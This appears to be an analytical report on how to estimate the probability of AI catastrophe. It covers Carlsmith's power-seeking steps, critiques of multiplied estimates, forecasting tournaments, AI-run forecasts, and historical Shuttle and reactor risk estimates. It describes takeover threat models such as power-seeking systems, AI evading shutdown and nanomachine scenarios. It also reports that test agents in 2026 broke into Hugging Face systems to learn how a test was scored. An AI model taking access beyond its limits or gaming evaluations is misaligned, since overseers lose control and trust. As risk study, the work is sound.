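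In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems, including Turner's. The argument, as he presents it, is that agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power and will disempower humanity in seeking it. A theorem about which choices best serve a goal can at most support the claim about motives. Whether a system that seeks power gets it also depends on its abilities and on what people do to stop it.

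### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six steps to an existential catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The steps involve what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as hacking, science or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own probabilities for the same steps.

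The table also shows what happens if each of Carlsmith's first five numbers is 15 percentage points lower or higher.

| Step | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 55% | 75% |
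| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 25% | 55% | 80% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** | **17%** | **30%** |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the third step, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He thought a system might pretend to be safe, but that this would be a fairly specific kind of behaviour. He also gave 40% to the fifth step. He thought people might still regain control after a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

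Changing every step by 15 points, a small amount for judgements like these, moves the total from 1% to 17%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The errors in the six numbers probably cancel out less than independent errors would, because a person who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about others.

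In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the steps. Both figures cover only catastrophes from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, not those from people misusing AI that does what they ask. Even for power-seeking AI, Carlsmith calls the product of the six numbers a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident.

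### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, the chance of surviving all six is 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages has turned out to be stronger than expected, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be much better than even. People who assign the numbers in advance often don't make that adjustment.

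They may also be reluctant to put any step above 90%, even when they should. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, and twenty to 12%, even if the outcome is certain. A single list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result.

Carlsmith acknowledges all of these problems. As a check, he merged his six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this does little to remove the bias, because he had become used to thinking in six steps. He also warns that merging steps can hide how many things have to happen.

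In the fault-tree experiment, people gave a cause of car trouble more weight when the diagram split it in two. Splitting can therefore bias an estimate, tending to raise it when any one item on the list would be enough to produce the outcome and to lower it when every item has to happen.

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's steps encourage readers to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity. But safety requires that nobody ever deploys such a system, which is much harder when there are many developers. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would is 65%. Lifland would rather describe a stable, safe state of the world and ask how likely people are to reach it. Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody deploys these systems, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general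 would bring in too much else, including misuse and disasters unrelated to AI.

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that people have to steer carefully to avoid them. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. On this view, it is survival, rather than ruin, that requires a series of steps to all happen. If survival took six steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of surviving would be 26% and the chance of ruin 74%.

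But the bias that may make Carlsmith's answer too low would make this one too high. Someone who never gives a step a probability above 90% can't give survival more than 53% when it depends on six steps, even if survival is certain. A forecaster can guard against this by estimating catastrophe and survival separately and distrusting both numbers if they don't add up to 100%. Carlsmith wrote a version that ends in survival, which gave about 95%, but he had deliberately made his numbers consistent, so this was not an independent check.

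In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the three merged steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's total. They differed most on the last step, whether badly aligned systems would disempower humanity, to which Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith 20%. Soares thinks a system that reasons well enough could design nanomachines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that stories of an AI takeover become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability. Breaking the estimates into steps thus revealed a specific disagreement about technology that the totals alone would not have shown.

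The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries instead that long chains of argument rely on imperfect concepts. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the terms keep the same meaning throughout, and even careful people find this difficult. Soares wrote that his idea of a dangerous AI system did not quite match Carlsmith's definition and that he would use his own, so Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5% are partly about different systems.

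Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them considered. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but there is no rule for how large the allowance should be.

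### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a version of Carlsmith's steps to argue for a much lower number. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% chance that AGI escapes control and causes a catastrophe. When Bates asked for the overall chance directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

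Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results were common because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% doesn't raise it.

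Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, which Bates calculated from their odds. Because the computer picked each answer independently, the arithmetic mean should be close to 18.7% again, and Bates describes it as perhaps around 15%.

To see which average a person should use for a credence, suppose one box of 100 balls contains 50 black balls and another box of 100 contains one. Someone tosses a coin to choose a box and then draws a ball from it. The chance that the ball is black is the arithmetic mean of 50% and 1%, or 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and anyone who sold bets on black at that price would lose money in the long run.

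Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining several people's opinions about one event. The survey answers are opinions, so Bates had some reason to use it. But Bates also concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, which treats the 5,000 results as possible worlds. In that case, the arithmetic mean gives the right odds for a bet. If the results are opinions instead, half of them being low doesn't mean there is an even chance that the world is safe.

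Picking answers independently causes a further problem. Suppose half of the respondents give 90% to each of two steps and the other half give 10% to each. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 81% for the first half and 1% for the second, an average of 41%. If the computer picks the answer for each step separately, it often combines one person's 90% with another's 10%, and the average falls to 25%. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

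Bates cares more about the spread of the results than about the 1.6%, and recommends more research into which kind of world we live in. According to the simulation, the most useful thing to learn would be whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to misbehave. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree most on roughly this question. This part of Bates's essay doesn't depend on the choice of average.

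### The objection that there is no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI forecasters, unlike astronomers forecasting asteroid impacts, have no trusted theory from which to deduce a probability. The closest attempts to deduce one assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and make further assumptions about how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than the astronomers'. They add that such calculations don't address whether people would lose control.

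This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have deduced a probability of 5%. Carlsmith makes no such claim, and he calls his numbers subjective and unstable. A structural argument can be useful without a theory if it shows whether a factor raises or lowers the probability, or limits the probability to a range. Someone who knows nothing about how locks work can still say that a second lock won't make a house easier to break into.

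The direction is often less clear with AI than with locks. Instrumental convergence suggests that systems that plan better will be more inclined to seek power. But more capable AI could also help people test, monitor and restrain other systems, so greater capability could raise or lower the overall risk.

A range is easier to get. Carlsmith's six steps multiply to one in a million only if each has a probability of about 10%, or if some are far less likely. Anyone who believes that figure can therefore say which steps they think are so unlikely, and others can examine their reasons. The six steps don't put a ceiling on the overall risk of catastrophe, because misuse and other routes could add to it.

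Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the ends of any such range are also guesses. That is true, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. But people have more evidence about some of the steps, such as whether companies have reasons to build AI systems that plan, than about the catastrophe as a whole. This makes the structure useful for arguing against extreme estimates, though it is too imprecise to decide between 2% and 20%.

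### Pathways without probabilities

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask how AI could lead to extinction, to a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or to a permanent loss of human control, but they give no estimates. They borrow the idea of failure-mode analysis from engineering, without the formal scores that engineers assign. They separate misaligned AI, misuse, failures within organisations and competition between developers because each starts differently and needs different safeguards. Misuse, for instance, can start with a system that does exactly what its user wants, so better alignment with the user would not prevent it.

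They also show which probabilities a forecaster would need. Let C be a disaster on the scale of civilisation and E any of the three permanent outcomes. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if the disaster happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers permanent outcomes that happen without a disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. A forecaster who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from it assumes, perhaps without noticing, that this term is zero. If a disaster has a 10% chance, people have an 80% chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after one, and gradual disempowerment without a disaster has a 3% chance, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 5%. Leaving out the last term would give 2%.

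The formula also helps explain how a safeguard can make both recoverable and permanent disasters less likely, yet lower the chance of recovering from a disaster if one occurs. In that example, the 10% consists of 8 points of recoverable disasters and 2 points of permanent ones. If a new safeguard reduced these to 2 points and 1.5 points, the chance of recovery would fall from 80% to 57%. That fall could easily mislead people into thinking the safeguard had made things worse, so Sienicki and Sienicki advise comparing total risks as well as the chance of recovery.

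They also warn about counting safeguards. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. But if none of the four can work without the same communications network, and that network breaks down 1% of the time, they all fail at least 1% of the time. A forecaster can find such a dependence by examining how the safeguards work, before choosing any probability.

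Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that researchers measure smaller quantities, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or of stopping it once detected. Researchers can measure these in present systems, but the results might not hold for more capable ones. Even with perfect measurements, they would still have to rely on judgement for the steps from a disaster to a permanent outcome.

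### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents disclosed in July 2026 support Carlsmith's first step, since hacking is one of the abilities he lists and the agents carried out multi-stage attacks. But an APS system has to outperform the best humans at such a task, and a successful break-in doesn't prove that. The break-ins add little to the case for the second step, which was already well supported because companies were competing to build agents.

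The incidents matter most for the third step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, and treats whether AI systems develop misaligned goals separately from whether they seek power to achieve them. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that training did not keep the agents within the limits people had set. The agents apparently broke in mainly to learn how a test was scored, so the attack is also evidence that systems will gain access they shouldn't have when it helps them achieve another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. It is much weaker evidence that they seek lasting power, because a system can break in for information and have no further use for the access.

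The third step also requires that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy, but these incidents happened during tests. A widely reported break-in may make developers and their customers more careful.

The incidents caused far less than the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth step. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots" before any failure of that size, and he gave that step only 65% partly because people might respond to them adequately. So he would have predicted roughly this kind of incident whether or not a disaster follows. How governments and companies respond to the break-ins should be better evidence about the fourth step than the break-ins themselves.

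The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last two steps, which concern whether AI could permanently disempower humanity and how bad that would be. If someone overreacted to the incidents by becoming certain of the first three steps, but kept Carlsmith's other numbers, their total would be 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 25%. To justify a higher number, they would need evidence that AI systems are more likely than Carlsmith thought to do enormous damage, or that people are less likely to regain control afterwards.

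## Whether skill at forecasting AI catastrophe can be measured

Carlsmith, Lifland and Soares used similar lists of steps but got probabilities of 5%, 30% and 77%. If their arguments don't settle which number to believe, it would help to know who has the best forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records have been invaluable for forecasts of political events. But they argue that no track record can show who is good at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

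### Scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

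Scoring rules therefore grade each forecast separately. If a forecaster gives an event a probability q, their Brier score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
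|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| One in a million | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | −13.8 | −0.000001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity | 0 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score if they report what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a chance p but reports q. Their expected Brier score is

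p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

They can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p.

Neither rule helps much with a single rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance with one who says one in a million. If no catastrophe happens, the second forecaster's log score is better by 0.01. That difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the absence of a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by only 1.01 to 1. If the deadline is 2100, even that much evidence won't be available until then, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

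### Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters

One event can't settle how skilled a forecaster is, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of forecasts on many other rare events can't either. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the exact probability of everything they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor say that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or around a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score. They conclude that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster systematically overestimates small risks.

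This report's own calculation from the essay's assumptions leads to a different conclusion. Let ε be 0.01, the lowest probability G assigns. G does worse than F only on events with a true probability below ε. Averaged over all events, G's expected loss relative to F, d, is about ε²/4 with the log score, or 0.000025, and ε³/3 with the Brier score, or about 0.0000003. So far this agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

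The next step is to compare that small loss with the effect of luck. In their example F and G forecast different events, so F might do worse just because F's events had more surprising results. If V is the variance of a single forecast's score, the number of forecasts each of them needs is

N = 1.645² × 2V/d²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. V is 1/4 for the log score and 7/180 for the Brier score, while Narayanan and Kapoor use about 0.1 for both. N is then about 2.1 billion for the log score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score, which is even more than they claimed.

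But forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, on 99% of them, so nearly all the luck cancels out. The formula for N then needs the variance of the difference between their scores on one question in place of 2V. This variance is about ε²/4 for the log score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score.

| | Log score | Brier score |
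|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Different questions, recalculated | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same questions, recalculated | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The numbers in the last row come from modelling luck as a bell curve. This is only roughly right, because very few of the events that separate F from G ever happen. Allowing for that raises the numbers to about 140,000 and 100,000.

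Most of these questions are also unnecessary, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the others don't help distinguish F from G. A tournament that asked only about such rare events would need 1,000 to 1,400 questions. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If G gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If G were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

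So people can detect overestimates of small risks, but they need many suitable questions, and Tetlock's volunteers forecast only about 500 events of all kinds in four years. Apart from the arithmetic, Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them. A forecaster could likewise be well calibrated on thousands of plane crashes and earthquakes and still be bad at judging AI. This seems a much better reason to doubt track records than the claim about a trillion forecasts.

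### Whether scoring rewards high guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Overestimating a small risk barely hurts a forecaster's score, but giving 0% to an event that then happens earns an infinitely bad log score, which the forecaster can never make up for. They conclude that an unsure forecaster who wants a good score should choose the higher end of their range.

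Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% or 0.0001%. The mean of these values is about 0.22%. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected score of any report depends only on that mean, so the best report is 0.22%. Reporting the top value, 1%, would worsen the expected log score by about 0.0045, nearly as much as the 0.0048 or so lost by reporting the middle value, 0.01%.

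Still, 0.22% is 22 times the median guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that forecasters have an incentive to report the mean, though they suggest the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. But the mean is the right credence, as in the earlier example of drawing a ball from one of two boxes. It is far above the median here only because the guesses span several orders of magnitude. If the guesses were 8%, 10% and 12%, the mean and median would both be 10%.

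Scoring gives forecasters an incentive to understate the probability of human extinction. Nobody can penalise them for giving too low a probability, because the penalty would apply only if everyone were dead. A forecaster who cared only about their score would report 0%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so the forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

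Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind up to 2024. They give these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument did little to close the gap. The tournament's report says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The institute's later adversarial collaboration had much the same result. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament participants' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. One scenario was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

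### The 2025 check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI's results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
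|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are hardly independent, since faster AI progress would raise all four. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting researchers treat the underestimates of AI since 2022 as one large, correlated error. In that case, the four results together may favour the experts' view by only between 2 and 4 to 1, little more than a single result would.

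The experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. This may be because experts expect their own field to move quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

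Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and on the AI questions the specialists did better. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. The advice was based on past research that found forecasting experts outperform specialists.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so the results don't favour either side.

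Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging such risks, because the questions were a poor test of it. Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can score well on such questions just by expecting things to go on as before, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a break from the past. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

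More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Even if one group clearly forecasts better, that might not settle whom to trust about catastrophe. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, and that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out. In Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

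### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts can be scored without waiting until 2100 through reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that someone who can't coordinate with the others will do best by working out the true answer and assuming that they will too. The 2022 tournament used this method for distant events. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

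Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, depends on two assumptions. Forecasters must be able to get closer to the truth by working harder, and they must have no easier way to guess the others' answers. Forecasters studying Covid-19 policies had data to work with, but there may be too little evidence about AI catastrophe for extra work to help. Everyone can also look up the median from the last tournament. If that median was 3%, a forecaster with good reasons for 0.1% or 30% would still expect a better score for writing something near 3%. Reciprocal scoring can then make forecasters agree more without making them more accurate.

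### Intermediate questions

Another substitute is to ask about nearer-term events that bear on the risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions. Each person built a tree of possible events and estimated how much each one would change the probability of what came later. The interviews produced 75 questions.

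Ordinary scoring can test only part of such a tree. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will evade shutdown by 2030, a 30% chance of catastrophe if one does, and a 1% chance if none does. Their p(doom) is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. We can score the 20% by 2030, and scoring many similar forecasts would show whether the forecaster predicts such events well. But the 30% and the 1% would remain untested, and p(doom) depends on them just as much.

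The questions also have to be precise enough to score, which can make them less relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support forecasts of AI milestones, give the example of a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was 96%. But the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy.

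### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which takes the median forecast of four models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

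AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models gave these forecasts on September 10:

| By | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

For AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is three times the figure from the institute's human experts, who gave 2% to a similar question in May and June. (Harford's column puts AIRO's figure at less than 5%, but the launch post gives 6%.)

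The models also forecast smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The thresholds combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so an event might qualify by killing 100,000 people or by doing $220 billion of damage. Harford sees forecasting smaller harms as an advantage, because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones.

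They could at least reveal a forecaster who is badly wrong about the smaller harms. If the models gave a 20% chance to each of 50 independent incidents and 25 of them happened, nobody should trust the models' other numbers much. But a good record on small incidents wouldn't show how often one grows into a catastrophe, just as scoring the 20% in the tree didn't test the 30%. Running AIRO every week doesn't add much evidence either, because 52 forecasts of the same event can be checked against only one outcome. And if the forecast stayed at 0.01% a year, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show, at the usual 95% standard, that it was too high.

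The case for trusting the models rests on their record with ordinary questions. In July 2026 the institute announced that an AI system had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But Astral Codex Ten lists several kinds of question on which the models' skill is doubtful or unknown, and forecasting AI catastrophe involves most of them. Nobody has yet shown that the models can forecast decades ahead, and, like human forecasters, they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

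They may also be weak at conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, the models then available did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO relies on conditional forecasts to estimate how progress in AI affects the risk. Each model first predicted the highest score any AI system would have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. When the models then assumed faster progress, at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

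Researchers at the institute are testing whether AI models can forecast the effects of a change by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to learn how often each outcome happens. They can then compare the forecasts with true probabilities, which nobody has for the real world. A model that does well will have shown skill only at forecasting Freeciv, so Narayanan and Kapoor's question about the election forecaster and the aliens will apply to it too.

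## How early risk estimates for new technologies turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AI catastrophe yet. But engineers and physicists have estimated the dangers of other technologies before anyone had much experience with them, and we can now compare some of those estimates with what happened.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The usual method for such estimates is probabilistic risk assessment. NASA's *PRA Overview* (2016) reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Whole reactors and spacecraft fail too rarely for analysts to estimate the risk by counting failures, so they calculate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of parts that fail more often, such as pumps and valves.

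Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If a failure requires several things to go wrong together, analysts multiply the probabilities of those things, provided they are independent. If any one of them would be enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

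Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. Both use the same electrical supply, which fails 0.1% of the time. Emergency cooling is lost if the supply fails or both pumps do, so the chance is about 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0011. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the core melts about once in 900,000 years. An analyst who used the right rates but forgot that the pumps share a supply would get once in 10 million years.

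### The Space Shuttle

NASA made little use of this method before January 1986, when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up and killed its crew. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could expect to lose only one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. Working engineers put the chance nearer 1 in 100.

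Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared these figures with the record of solid-fuel rockets, of which each Shuttle used two. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the record because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0", which seems to confuse the safety required of the Shuttle with its actual safety.

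NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The table includes two earlier estimates from the longer version of *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

| Who made the estimate | Basis | Chance of loss per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
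|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | Judgement and failure data | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| NASA managers, by 1986 | Confidence in crewed flight | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA engineers, by 1986 | Working experience | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |

The chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. This comparison may make the engineers' judgment look better than it was, because Feynman collected their views after Challenger, when a low number would have been hard to defend. But Weatherwax published his estimate three years before the accident, and it was within a factor of two of the eventual loss rate.

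NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. A press report reposted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger accident. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights before the accident was only about 7%, so either NASA was lucky or these figures are somewhat too high. They also come from a model, built by people who knew about both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

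*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. On several of those flights, before a seal failed on Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood the joint.

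*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that a detailed risk assessment just before Challenger would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. If the true level was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but much smaller than that of NASA's managers, whose estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000.

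### Nuclear power

The first large risk assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed in 1975 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team drew event trees and fault trees for two American reactors and estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300 years.

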